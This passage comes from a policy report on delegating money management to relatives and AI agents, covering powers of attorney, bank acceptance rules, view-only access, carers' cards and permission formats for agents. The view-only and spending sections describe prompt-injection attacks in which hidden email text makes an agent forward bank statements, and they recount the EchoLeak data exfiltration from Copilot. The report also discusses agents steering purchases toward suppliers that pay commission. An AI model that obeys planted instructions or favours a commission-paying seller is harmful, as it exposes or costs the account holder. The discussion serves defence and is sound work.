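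Under the Uniform Act, an attorney must do what he knows the account holder reasonably expects, even if nobody wrote it down, and consider her best interest only where he does not know what she expects. English law always applies a best-interests test, which takes her wishes into account. For example, Margaret might pay £30 a month for a landline she rarely uses because she likes having it. If David knows this, he should normally keep paying under the Uniform Act. Under English law, he would weigh her attachment to the landline against the cost, and would probably keep paying too, unless money became tight.

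People who use AI agents also need to separate instructions from preferences. A monthly limit set at the bank works like a binding instruction, because the bank refuses any payment that would exceed it. A request typed to the agent, such as "try to stay with my current supplier", works more like a preference. The agent will usually take it into account, but the bank never sees it and so cannot enforce it. Margaret should therefore put anything important into the bank's limits wherever she can.

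### What an attorney owes

Section 114 of the Uniform Act sets three duties that the account holder cannot remove. The attorney must follow her reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act honestly and stay within the grant. His other duties, which the document can change, include being loyal to her, avoiding conflicts of interest that would impair his judgement, keeping records, and taking the care that other attorneys ordinarily take in similar circumstances.

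More skilled attorneys face a higher standard of care. If Margaret chooses an accountant as her attorney because of his expertise, or because he claimed to have it, a court must consider that expertise when it decides whether he was careful enough. Under the same principle, a company that advertises its AI agent as an expert shopper would find it harder to argue, after a bad purchase, that customers should have expected mistakes.

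An attorney who breaks his duties must restore the account holder's property to the value it would otherwise have had, and repay any money he took from it for his own legal defence. The power of attorney can excuse honest mistakes in advance, but not dishonesty or reckless indifference to her interests. In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is similarly forgiving. An attorney who has considered the matters it lists needs only a reasonable belief that his decision is in her best interests, so David does not break the law just because a sensible choice turns out badly.

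Duties also help when the document doesn't cover a situation. If Margaret's boiler fails in January, David can use a general power over her money to get it repaired, because he knows she hates being cold and that the repair is plainly good for her. With a fixed list of approved payees, he would first have to get the plumber added. Broad powers let an attorney handle events nobody foresaw, and the attorney's duties are the main reason people can safely grant such powers.

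### When a bank can rely on the document

A valid power of attorney is no use if the bank refuses it. In the survey behind the Uniform Act, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting others to accept one, and another 17% frequent difficulty. The Act therefore protects banks that accept the document and penalises those that refuse it without good reason.

Section 119 lets a bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith treat it as valid unless the bank actually knows of a problem, such as a forged signature or an attorney exceeding his authority. The bank does not have to investigate David. If it has doubts, it can ask him to certify the facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a lawyer's opinion on a legal point. A bank that works through employees is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. It can therefore be protected if the clerk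 does not know that Margaret has dismissed David, even if a colleague in another department does.

Under section 120, the bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of these assurances, and five more after it receives the assurance. It cannot insist on its own form. If it wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs. States can choose to apply these penalties only to powers made on a standard form.

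The bank may still refuse if it knows that David's authority has ended, or believes in good faith that the document is invalid or does not cover what he wants to do. It may also refuse if it has told the local adult protection service that David may be abusing or exploiting his mother, or knows that someone else has. It may not refuse merely because it prefers to deal with Margaret in person.

This bargain leaves much of the risk with the account holder. If David forges the document and the bank accepts it in good faith, the bank is protected and Margaret has to try to recover the money from her son. NCCUSL accepted that result because otherwise banks would keep refusing genuine documents, and more families would have to ask a court to appoint someone.

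Lawmakers could offer banks a similar bargain for AI agents. A bank would have to accept an agent with its own credential and a properly signed permission, and would be protected if the agent later misused that permission. This would improve on the blanket refusals of 2026, but the protection should be narrower than section 119's. A bank that pays more than the permission allows should lose its protection, because its computer can easily check every payment against a machine-readable limit, whereas a clerk can hardly investigate David's character.

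### Writing Margaret's permission for a computer

Written as the kind of structured permission that South and colleagues recommend, Margaret's grant to a bill-paying AI agent might look like this:

```
{
  "account_holder": "Margaret",
  "delegate": "bill-paying AI agent",
  "account": "current account",
  "action": "make payment",
  "payees": ["gas company", "electricity company"],
  "limit": "150 GBP per calendar month",
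  "ends": "2027-12-31",
  "may_pass_on": false
}
```

A real version would use the companies' account numbers instead of their names, and the bank would refuse any payment that didn't satisfy every line. Some of Margaret's wishes can be written this way much more accurately than others.

| What Margaret wants | What the bank's computer can check |
|---|---|
| Pay only the gas and electricity companies | Whether the receiving account is on the list |
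| Spend no more than £150 a month | Whether this payment would take the month's total above £150 |
| Stop at the end of 2027 | The date |
| Make no gifts | The same list of payees, if the AI agent cannot add to it |
| Pay a bill only if it looks right | Partly, by comparing the amount with earlier bills |
| Act in my best interests | Nothing in the payment request answers this |

A person's best interests are hard to turn into a rule because they depend on facts outside the bank's records. Perhaps Margaret is about to move in with David and should not sign a two-year electricity contract. A programmer could substitute a measurable instruction, such as "choose the cheapest tariff", but that would move her to a supplier with terrible telephone support to save £4 a year. An AI agent told to act "in her best interests" may often choose sensibly, but the bank cannot check its choice, and a prompt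 injection attack could change it.

Most software permissions are vaguer than Margaret's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how AI agents get permission to act. Its example is "files.read", a common permission to read files. This doesn't specify the purpose (the gap Bucci and Lu described), which files matter, who may see the contents or when the task is over. If Margaret asks an AI agent to add up last year's gas bills, "files.read" may also let it open her will and her hospital letters. If the agent can also send email, a planted instruction could make it email them to a stranger, even though each permission looked harmless when she granted it.

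Surapani and colleagues recommend an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the permitted actions, the things they may affect, the recipients, the period and how far the AI agent can delegate its authority. Margaret's permission above is a small example of such an envelope. They also argue a system should check permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of trusting it for a whole session because it signed in correctly. The AI model then only proposes an action, and a separate part of the system decides whether to allow it.

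An envelope also has to account for changes in the software. An update might let an AI agent that Margaret approved to read her calendar make payments as well. Surapani and colleagues think such a change should require fresh approval. A human attorney does not gain legal powers by learning new skills, so David would still have no right to sell Margaret's house if he learned how to do it.

### Passing authority on to other programs

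An AI agent often gives part of its task to another program. Margaret's might ask one program to compare electricity tariffs and a second to fill in the supplier's forms. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe six types of delegation that a system for controlling such chains should support:

- Full delegation lets the AI agent do everything the user could do, much as password-sharing does.
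- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, such as gas and electricity payments.
- Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, for instance while Margaret is in hospital. The computer then needs a reliable way to find out whether she is there.
- Temporal delegation starts or ends at a set time.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times a delegate can pass authority on. A limit of zero forbids it altogether.
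- Group delegation, like a power that joint attorneys must use together, needs approval from more than one person.

One permission can combine several of these. Margaret's is scoped and temporal, and the line "may_pass_on: false" sets its depth to zero. The law on powers of attorney also restricts delegation. Under section 201 of the Uniform Act, an attorney can pass on his authority only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not let Margaret give David the power to appoint a substitute or successor, although she can name a replacement herself.

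Where a delegate can pass authority on, the next delegate should get the same authority or less. Suppose Margaret lets David spend up to £500 a month on household bills, and he lets an AI agent spend up to £150 a month on energy. If *D* is the set of payments David may make and *A* is the set he allows the AI agent, the agent may make only the payments in both sets:

*D* ∩ *A*

If David mistakenly writes £1,000 in the AI agent's permission, the agent can still spend no more than £500, because he cannot grant authority he never had. Without this rule, he could easily escape any limit on his authority, such as the one on large gifts, by creating an AI agent with the power to make them and telling it to send him the money.

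Ibrahim and Li enforce the rule by storing permissions as a network of links between people, AI agents and resources. An agent gets access only if an unbroken chain of delegation leads back to a person who has access and the resource falls within the agent's current scope. In their example, Bob can read a folder of design documents and delegates to an AI agent for one hour. The agent can read the folder during that hour if it is working in the right part of the organisation. When the hour ends, the link expires and the agent loses access.

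Scopes are harder to compare when they do not involve numbers. A computer can check that £150 is less than £500, but somebody has to specify whether "switch electricity supplier" falls within "manage household bills". Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that each field has to work out its own ordering.

Limiting each permission does not by itself limit the total. If an AI agent has £150 to spend and gives each of three other programs a £150 limit, no program has more authority than the agent had, but together they could spend £450. The bank therefore has to count all their payments against a single £150 allowance. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the field's main unsolved problems. This is fairly simple for bank payments, because all the money leaves through one bank, but much harder when the programs are collecting pieces of private information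 from different companies.

### Whether a duty can bind an AI agent

An AI agent cannot owe Margaret a legal duty, and a court cannot punish it as it can punish David. Under the Uniform Act, an attorney must be a person, company or other legal entity. Under English law, an attorney must be an adult or, for financial matters only, a trust corporation, which is a company qualified to manage property for others. A fair objection is that if Margaret gives an AI agent wide powers and tells it to act in her best interests, she takes on the risk of a broad grant without the duties that justify it. Even if the developer trained the agent to be helpful, that training gives her no claim when the agent fails.

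One reply is to place the duty on the company that develops or operates the AI agent. A company has money and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The Uniform Act's wording gives this idea some support. A power of attorney can be any record that authorises a person to act in the account holder's place, whatever its title, and a company counts as a person. An electronic process can serve as a signature, and a company can accept the role by starting to act. An American who clicks "agree" and lets a company's AI agent run her finances could therefore argue that she has made the company her attorney.

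The company would probably answer that it only supplied a tool and that the customer made the payments herself. Its terms might also exclude the duties of loyalty and care, as the Uniform Act allows. The terms could not exclude the duties to be honest and to follow her known expectations, but she would have to prove that the company, and not just its software, had broken those duties. Robinhood's terms make customers accept all the risk of an AI agent's orders, which suggests that companies will not volunteer for more responsibility.

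David has duties of his own if he hands the bills to an AI agent. Under section 114, an attorney who properly passes on his authority is not liable for another person's mistakes if he chose and monitored that person carefully. Software is not a person, so a court might treat the AI agent as David's tool and judge him directly on the care he took. Installing the first app he found and never looking at a statement would probably not be careful enough. But if David was careful and the company's terms exclude liability, Margaret may have nobody to claim from.

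Loyalty is hardest to secure when the company earns money from the purchases its AI agent makes. When OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged sellers a small fee on each completed purchase and said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. That may well be true, but customers cannot easily check. Suppose an AI agent is choosing Margaret's electricity tariff. One supplier would charge her £1,100 a year and pays no commission, while another would charge £1,160 and pays the AI company £40. If the agent picks the second, Margaret pays £60 more and will probably never know. If it did the same for 100,000 customers, the company would earn £4 million and the customers would pay £6 million more.

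Under the Uniform Act, an attorney who acts carefully and in the account holder's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. NCCUSL chose this rule because most attorneys are relatives who own property jointly with the account holder or expect to inherit from her. Margaret knows that her son David may inherit her money and trusts him anyway. She is unlikely to know which electricity suppliers pay an AI company commission, so the leniency that makes sense for David is much harder to justify for the company. AI companies should at least be required to disclose commissions, and preferably to pass them on to the customer or refuse them.

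The objection about duty matters little for Margaret's £150 permission, because the bank's limits provide nearly all the protection. It is much stronger when an AI agent chooses suppliers or invests savings, because the agent can favour someone else's interests without breaking any limit she sets. For those tasks, she needs a company that accepts liability in writing and takes no money from sellers. Until she finds one, the AI agent can compare the tariffs and David can choose.

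## View-only access and alerts

An AI agent that only compares electricity tariffs needs to read Margaret's bills but not pay them. Some banks and hospitals already give human helpers this kind of view-only access. With it, David could see his mother's balance and every payment from her account, but the bank would not let him move any money.

### A separate login for the helper

The American bank Huntington launched Caregiver Banking in December 2024, as Allen reports in *Responding to Elder Financial Fraud With a Program for Caregivers*. Huntington's *Benefits of Caregiver Banking* sets out the steps. If Margaret banked there, she would sign in, enter David's name, email address and phone number, and pick the accounts he may see. David would then have 24 hours to accept an emailed invitation. If he wasn't already a customer, he would prove his identity and create his own username and password.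 He wouldn't learn Margaret's login details or see the accounts she didn't pick.

At first David can only view the accounts Margaret has shared with him. She can later let him pay companies she has already set up as payees, or move money between the shared accounts. She can also suspend or remove him, and he cannot expand his own access. Huntington does not offer the service for powers of attorney, so a family has to arrange it while the account holder can still sign in and make the choices herself.

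Alerts save the helper from repeatedly checking the account. The bank's computer compares each payment or balance with a threshold and sends a message when one crosses it. Altabank, another American bank, emails a helper about low balances and recent transactions, according to its *Tools for Seniors*. It also offers printed monthly statements for monitoring, which suit a helper who doesn't bank online.

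The right threshold for an alert is hard to choose. Margaret has £12,000, so a low-balance alert set at £500 would not go off until a thief had taken more than £11,500. An alert for payments above £200 would flag a £2,000 transfer, but not a dishonest cleaner who takes £90 a week, or £4,680 a year. If David asks for an alert about every payment, he may get 40 a month and stop reading them. Many British bank transfers arrive within seconds, so he will often hear about a theft only after the money has gone.

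### How few banks offer it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator, has for years encouraged banks to offer view-only access and low-balance alerts to people who help with someone's money. *CFPB suggests banking practices to promote financial health of older Americans* (ABA Banking Journal, 2022) covered this advice, which appeared in a study of overdraft fees. A helper can sometimes prevent these fees by noticing that the balance is falling. The ABA Banking Journal, which the American Bankers Association publishes, has also recommended view-only access and alerts for unusual spending.

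Huntington is one of at least three banks addressing this need, although American Banker's *Huntington offers way for caregivers to manage money* reports that a Huntington executive told investors it was the only one in the country. Besides Altabank's monitoring service, Amboy Bank's *Enhanced Security for Consumers* offers a view-only login and lets the customer restrict which accounts it covers.

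Lees looked at 18 banks and building societies in Britain and found that three advertised notifications to a trusted person, and only one gave a helper partial access to the account. The true numbers may be a little higher, because some firms arrange help that they don't mention on their websites. One carer told Lees that the bank allowed only one person to use an account online, so the carer had to visit a branch to see a statement. At another bank, a carer with a power of attorney could see the other person's accounts in the carer's own banking app.

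Account alerts are already common. CFPB's *National Age-Friendly Banking Survey* (2026) covered 2,721 American adults with bank accounts and was conducted in early 2024. About 60% received alerts about suspicious activity on their own account, and 40% about payments above a certain size. A bank that can text Margaret about a large payment could also text David, once it had her consent and his number.

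Estimates of how many people might use such a service vary. In the CFPB survey, 12% of adults were helping someone else with financial tasks, while AARP's *Age-Friendly Banking* reports that one in four adults is a financial caregiver. The two surveys probably defined help differently. Only 5.5% of the CFPB's respondents aged 60 or over said they were receiving help. That figure may be too low, because people with advanced dementia seldom answer surveys and a father may not think of his daughter's weekly look at his statement as help.

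### Proxy accounts for medical records

Researchers know more about view-only access in health care than in banking. A patient portal is a website or app where people read their test results, book appointments and write to their doctors. A proxy account gives a relative a separate login to the patient's part of the portal. In England, a GP practice can link a son's NHS App to his mother's record and decide whether he may order her prescriptions, book her appointments or read her notes.

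For *Security and Privacy Risks Associated With Adult Patient Portal Accounts in US Hospitals* (2020), Latulipe, Mazumder and colleagues surveyed 102 hospitals by telephone and found that 68% offered proxy accounts to people caring for adult patients. Only 19% of those hospitals let the patient limit what the proxy could see, so a woman who wanted her son to check her appointments usually had to show him everything else too. Staff at 45% of the hospitals endorsed sharing the patient's password.

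That last figure is less surprising when a hospital offers no proxy accounts for adults. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, an interview study, notes that health systems without them may recommend sharing the login. But many families share passwords even where proxy accounts exist. *Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations*, a research review, found that few carers formally register as proxies. More often, they sign in as the patient.

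The same review found overwhelmingly positive results when carers did use a portal, including better access to information and better coordinated care. Some of this benefit may come from the carers themselves, since those who used portals tended to be better at navigating the health system and might have kept track of appointments and test results without one.

A shared password also leaves the doctor unsure who is reading and writing the messages. If Margaret writes to her GP about low mood, David may read the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes programs that try to identify messages the patient did not write. These would be less necessary if every carer had their own login. Only 12 of the studies in the review (3.3%) looked at proxies and shared access, so the evidence is still thin.

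Even a proper proxy account removes one safeguard, the chance to notice abuse in person. Doctors interviewed for *An Untapped Potential in Primary Care* described speaking to the patient and the carer separately, and looking for signs of abuse in the patient's body and behaviour. They doubted that they could do this through a portal. Bank clerks lose much the same chance when a helper starts using a customer's account online.

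### Delegating an email account

General online platforms also have delegates, most often assistants who answer an employer's email. Gmail lets the owner of a personal account add up to ten delegates. Each signs in with their own Google account and can read, send and delete messages, but cannot change the owner's password. When a delegate sends a message, it shows both the delegate's address and the owner's, so the recipient can tell who sent it, which a shared login would hide.

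Margaret can give a program narrower access to her Gmail account than she can give her son. Gmail has no read-only setting for human delegates, but an app can request a token that lets it only read messages, only send them, or only see who wrote them and when.

### What a second pair of eyes achieves

A helper with view-only access can notice that the account holder has paid the gas bill twice, or that a stranger has started receiving £50 a week. Lees argues that notifications can also give early warning of a mental health crisis, since a burst of unusual spending may be among the first signs. The helper can then phone and ask about the spending more tactfully than a bank's fraud software can.

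Altabank also recommends its monitoring service for watching the helper. If David pays the bills and his sister has view-only access, she can see whether he is also paying himself. An account holder who worries about giving one person too much control can add a second person who can see the account but not move money.

How much money this saves is unknown. Huntington's executives told investors that the response to Caregiver Banking had been encouraging, but American Banker reported no figures for losses prevented. Huntington tells customers that a caregiver has no legal responsibility for the account, so David could watch his mother lose her savings and do nothing without breaking any duty to the bank.

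### The cost of being watched

Margaret gives up some privacy for this protection. A helper who wants only to catch fraud can also see from her statement what she gives to her church, how often she buys wine, and that she took a taxi to a clinic she hasn't told anyone about.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) studied what older people prefer to hide. They interviewed ten low-income older adults in the United States who reported cognitive decline, along with a relative, friend or neighbour who helped each of them. Each pair gave three interviews about a week apart, the first lasting around 90 minutes and the others 30.

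Many of the older adults hid from their children how much help they needed. One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and relied on neighbours to help her dress each day. She left her front door unlocked so they could get in, and made sure her son didn't find out. He worked full time and had three children, and she wanted to stay independent of him for as long as she could. Others got lifts to appointments from a neighbour, whom they told only the time and place.

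Lee and colleagues conclude that older adults cared more about controlling what others could see than about efficiency. This challenges the common assumption among designers of software for carers that everyone involved should see everything. A bank makes the same assumption if it offers David either a full view of Margaret's account or no view at all, and some parents given that choice would share nothing.

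But secrecy also hid dangers. The researchers visited homes where piles of belongings had narrowed the paths between rooms, and met people who skipped meals and cancelled medical appointments. A son who knew about these problems might have helped. The study is small, and only one of the ten carers was an adult child, so it gives much more evidence about why parents keep secrets than about how their children would respond if they knew.

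Helpers can be discreet about the help they give. One man in the study proudly showed the researchers his alarms and digital calendar while his wife silently mouthed "no". She later explained that he often missed essential things, and that she quietly dealt with them so he could keep the role. An alert to both their phones each time he forgot a bill would have ended that arrangement.

People with mental health problems also have mixed feelings. Ben Naceur, of the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, observes that they may already feel they are losing control. She favours tools that let the account holder grant or withhold each permission separately. Patients have asked for similar control over their medical records. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* cites earlier research which found that they also wanted to know who had looked at their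 records and when. Banks could easily give Margaret a list of the times David viewed her account.

### How an AI agent that reads can leak

View-only access is the natural first permission to give an AI agent. The agent cannot move money out of Margaret's account, and she can judge its advice before she lets it make payments. Several large American banks also let outside AI agents view accounts but not make payments.

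However, an AI agent with view-only access may not be able to keep a secret, as a human helper usually can. Through prompt injection, an attacker can plant an instruction to reveal information as easily as one to send money. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving one AI agent access to private data, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. When an agent has all three, a stranger can write text that instructs it to send out the private data.

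Suppose Margaret's AI agent can read her bank account and email and can also send messages. A criminal emails her a fake notice about a gas refund. The email contains instructions to the agent, hidden from her in white text on a white background, to forward her last three bank statements to "the refunds team". When she asks the agent whether any bills are due, it opens the notice, follows the hidden instructions and sends the statements. No money has moved, so no payment alert goes off. The criminal now knows where she banks, whom she pays and how much she has, and can use these details to impersonate her bank over the phone.

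In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published a real attack of this kind, called EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads workers' emails and files. The researchers sent a worker an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the worker later asked Copilot a related question, it read that email along with confidential material and put some of the material into the web address of an image. The worker's computer then tried to load the image, which sent the data to the researchers. The worker didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

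Copilot could leak information without permission to send email, because loading an image was enough. Anyone who gives an AI agent view-only access therefore has to consider every way information can leave, including through web pages the agent opens and links it writes.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues tested a fictitious banking assistant in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents During Task Execution* (2025). On average, their attacks succeeded about 20% of the time across 16 tasks and about 15% across a larger set of 48. Most models avoided revealing a password on its own but gave away other personal details. Newer models probably resist better, but a criminal can send the same email to many people. If an AI agent obeyed one such email in 1,000, a million emails would expose 1,000 accounts.

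### Reading less and sending separately

The simplest protection is to give the AI agent less to leak. To compare energy tariffs it needs the dates and amounts of Margaret's gas and electricity payments, and perhaps the bills themselves. Her permission could look like this:

```
{
  "account_holder": "Margaret",
  "delegate": "tariff-comparing AI agent",
  "action": "read",
  "payees": ["gas company", "electricity company"],
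  "fields": ["date", "amount"],
  "period": "last 12 months",
  "ends": "2027-01-31"
}
```

If she pays each of the two companies monthly, the AI agent receives 24 dates and 24 amounts for a 12-month period. With access to the whole statement and 40 payments a month, it would receive 480 entries, including payments to the church and the clinic. The bank has to filter the entries before it sends them, because telling the AI agent to ignore the other 456 would be useless against an attacker who can give it new instructions.

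The other protection is to separate reading from sending. One program, with no internet connection, could read Margaret's bills and calculate that she uses 2,700 units of electricity a year. A second could search the web for tariffs using only that number and her region. A malicious web page might manipulate the second program, but could steal little from it. The first program should pass on a number rather than free text, because free text could contain a hidden instruction.

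This makes the AI agent less convenient, because when a supplier asks about Margaret's account, she or David has to approve the reply. That approval is worth the trouble for a task that combines private data, strangers' text and outgoing messages, as long as the person giving it reads the message first. An AI agent that only watches for double payments needs no outgoing channel except an alert to one fixed phone number.

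### Where the American data rule stands

American regulators had planned to make this kind of limited, view-only access a standard right. The rule that the CFPB issued in October 2024 under section 1033 would have required banks with at least $850 million in assets to share data electronically with companies the customer authorised. The data included 24 months of transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. Those companies would have had to collect only what they reasonably needed for the service she had requested, and to renew her permission every year. Under that limit, an AI company comparing tariffs could hardly have justified collecting two years of pharmacy payments.

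The rule is not in operation. A federal court put its compliance dates on hold on 29 October 2025, according to CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes how the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed while the bureau was barred from enforcing the rule. In August 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that the bureau had sent a replacement to the White House for review, which ordinarily takes up to 90 days. The replacement's contents were not yet public, and a public comment period must follow before any new rule becomes final.

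The bureau reopened the question of whether banks may charge outside companies for the data. Such charges could make a free tariff-comparing service uneconomic. The bureau also reopened the question of who can act as a customer's authorised representative, and a narrow definition could exclude AI agents and perhaps some human helpers. Until a new rule takes effect, read-only access for an American customer's AI agent depends largely on what her bank chooses to offer.

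### Margaret's neighbour

Suppose Margaret pays her neighbour Joan £20 a week for help with dressing and doesn't want her son David to know. She lets an AI agent read her whole account to look for fraud. David, who has permission to see only her energy bills, asks the agent whether his mother is paying anybody he hasn't heard of. A truthful answer would reveal Margaret's secret, but if Joan is taking advantage of her, withholding the answer would help Joan avoid being caught.

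The AI agent should show David only what Margaret has allowed him to see, just as it should not spend more for him than he may spend himself. It can tell him it can't discuss her other payments, and it can raise Joan's payments with Margaret.

Margaret could also decide in advance when David should be told about her payments. For example, she might ask the AI agent to alert him if payments to any one person exceed £60 a week. The agent would read all her transactions, but David would see only the alerts, so he would learn less about her life than he would from a view-only login. The company running the agent might learn much more than David, which is a reason to choose one that doesn't keep the data.

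Under that arrangement, Joan's £20 would stay private, but David would get an alert if it rose to £100. If Joan were doing nothing for the money, Margaret could lose £1,040 a year before anyone else noticed. While Margaret still has the capacity to make that choice, she is entitled to accept the risk to keep her privacy.

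## Spending limits, carers' cards and separate accounts

David cannot buy Margaret's groceries if he can only read her statements. He needs to be able to spend her money, and a bank can cap the amount so that her full £12,000 is not exposed. The cap limits the damage from theft, a lost card or an honest mistake, and the bank can apply it without judging David's character.

### Four kinds of cap

A limit per payment blocks any single purchase above a set amount. With a limit of £50, David could buy food but not a television. He could still spend £1,000 in an afternoon by making 20 payments of £50. A limit per period prevents this by capping the total he can spend in a day, week or month.

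A bank can also restrict where a card works. Card networks give every shop a four-digit merchant category code, such as 5411 for supermarkets and 7995 for betting, and the bank can refuse payments by code. According to Lees, the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute suggested using these codes to block gambling. Three British banks introduced such a block in 2018, and around 18 banks and building societies now have one. The code describes the shop and not the goods, so a card that works only in supermarkets can still buy gift cards, which are easy to resell.

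The fourth method is to put only the money needed in a separate account. The oldest version is an envelope with £60 in it for the shopping. A separate account is the most reliable cap because it doesn't depend on the bank applying a rule correctly to each payment. Someone has to refill it, though, and if the bank tops it up automatically every week, it gives no more protection than a weekly limit.

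### Cards for helpers and cards for account holders

A carers' card is a payment card for a trusted helper. It has its own spending limit, and the account holder can cancel it. Some cards draw on the main current account up to a limit, and others draw on a separate pot that the account holder fills. Starling's Connected card, launched in April 2020, drew on a separate pot that could hold up to £200. The helper could not use the card online or at a cash machine.

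With such a card, David has his own PIN and his purchases show up separately from Margaret's. He can also easily start and stop helping. Lees gives the example of a man whose anxiety keeps him indoors. The man usually spends £100 a week on shopping, so he gives his sister a card with a £100 weekly limit and turns it off when he feels better. A power of attorney would be a clumsy way to arrange this.

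Lees argues that the bank's checks should be proportionate to the risk. A duplicate of Margaret's debit card could let a helper spend everything she has, so a bank has good reason to investigate before issuing one. A card limited to £100 a week carries much less risk, so it needs fewer checks. Caps can therefore make help both safer and quicker to arrange, which matters to families who would otherwise share a PIN.

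Some cards limit the account holder instead. The American company True Link sells a prepaid Visa card for people who need protection when they spend, including people with dementia. A relative loads the card and can block particular shops, types of shop or cash withdrawals. If Margaret carried one, she could still buy her own lunch, but a telephone fraudster who got the card number could take no more than the balance on the card. This is more intrusive than a carers' card, because David would be limiting how Margaret spends her own money.

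### What British banks offer and what they can enforce

Seven of the 18 British banks and building societies in Lees's review offered a carers' card. Thirteen offered a third-party mandate, three offered alerts to a helper, and one offered partial control of the account.

There could have been more carers' cards. The NatWest banking group introduced them during the pandemic for customers who couldn't leave home, then withdrew them when the restrictions ended. Experts told Lees that banks worry about fraud and money-laundering rules, and that old computer systems are hard to change. NatWest's experience suggests that a bank can overcome these obstacles quickly when it wants to.

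Lees asked people with mental health problems about a card for a helper, and about half of those who answered were interested. Only 71 people answered, and all of them had let someone else use their banking services or had considered it, so the wider public may be less keen. Nobody knows how many people use the existing cards, and few members of the institute's research panel had heard of them.

Limits written into a power of attorney are harder to use. Lees found that many online banking and card systems cannot enforce them, so the attorney has to act in a branch, where staff can read the document.

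An account holder who sets a sensible limit therefore gets worse service than one who sets none. If Margaret gives David unlimited power, he may be able to pay her bills from his phone. If she limits him to £1,000 a month, he has to travel to a branch each time, and many branches have closed. He may give up and use her password, to which the £1,000 limit doesn't apply.

Banks can already count spending, since they apply daily limits to cash withdrawals, but many seem to lack a way to attach a limit to one person who uses the account. Until they have one, the £1,000 limit only places a duty on David. If he takes £5,000, Margaret has a claim against him, but the limit doesn't stop him from taking the money.

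### How much Margaret could lose

The most a dishonest delegate can take depends on the size of the cap and on how long the misuse goes unnoticed. Let *M* be the money the delegate can reach, *C* the cap for each period, *p* the length of the period in days, and *T* the number of days before anyone notices. Then

loss ≤ min(*M*, *C* × (⌈*T*/*p*⌉ + 1))

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up", and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The formula adds one because misuse can begin near the end of one period and finish partway through another.

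Suppose David's card has a limit of £200 a week that resets every Monday, and a thief steals it on a Sunday. The thief can spend £200 that day and another £200 on Monday. If nobody notices for 28 days, the thief can use five weekly limits, and Margaret can lose £1,000. With a rolling limit, the bank adds up spending over the previous seven days each time someone uses the card. The 28 days then contain four seven-day blocks, so the most she can lose is £800.

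| What the delegate can use | Most Margaret could lose in 28 days |
|---|---|
| Card with a £200 limit that resets every Monday | £1,000 |
| Card with a £200 limit over any seven days | £800 |
| Separate account holding £300, with no automatic top-up | £300 |
| Margaret's full login | £12,000 or more |

The last figure could exceed £12,000 because her pension keeps arriving and a thief might also use an overdraft or borrow in her name.

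Checking the account more often can protect her better than lowering the limit. With the Monday reset, halving the limit to £100 reduces the possible loss from £1,000 to £500, while keeping the £200 limit and checking every seven days reduces it to £400.

These are worst cases. A dishonest helper who still has to buy Margaret's food and pay her bills can steal less, because she needs about £180 of the £200 each week. He could take £20 a week, or £100 over the five weeks, before she noticeably ran short of food. A stranger who finds the card doesn't have to leave money for her food and bills.

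A cap set at the £180 average would leave even less to steal, but about half of all weeks cost more than that. If the supermarket refuses David's card the week before Christmas, he will probably ask his mother for her PIN. The cap should be high enough that an honest helper rarely reaches it.

### Robinhood's accounts for AI agents

An AI agent can spend its whole allowance before anyone notices. If it has a £200 weekly limit that resets at midnight on Sunday and it goes wrong a minute before, it could spend £400 within minutes. Frequent checks can't prevent this, so the amount of money the agent can reach matters more than it does with a human helper, which favours separate accounts.

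In May, Robinhood (2026) announced separate trading accounts for AI agents and a virtual card they can use for shopping. An agent can trade only with what the customer deposits in its account, and the customer receives a notification of each trade and has a button to shut the agent off. The virtual card is a card number with no plastic card, and the customer sets its spending limit. Fortune (2026) reported that the payment companies Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for AI agents.

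According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, customers can choose to approve every purchase on the card themselves, but they must set a monthly limit if they turn approvals off. This is a sensible rule because it stops a hurried customer from removing both protections.

The trading account also restricts what the AI agent can do. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the agent's available actions, such as looking up prices and placing or cancelling orders. None withdraws money or sends it to another person, so a criminal who took over the agent through prompt injection could not transfer the balance directly. He could still make the agent buy shares that he wanted to sell at an inflated price.

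The service at first let agents trade only shares, but Finder, a comparison site, reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency. Options are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, and they can lose all their value within days. A customer who deposited $300 can still lose no more than $300 if the agent only buys, but is now more likely to lose all of it. By the standard of Surapani and colleagues, such an expansion should require the customer's fresh approval.

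Finder reports that about 200,000 customers had opened these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them. These figures show demand, but not whether customers made money or how often an agent did something its user hadn't intended. Robinhood leaves all the risk with customers, so limiting the deposit is their main protection.

### Signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A monthly limit says how much an AI agent may spend but nothing about what it should buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to deal with both. It is a set of technical rules that shops, payment companies and makers of AI agents can all follow. Its central element is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. (These are unrelated to banks' third-party mandates.)

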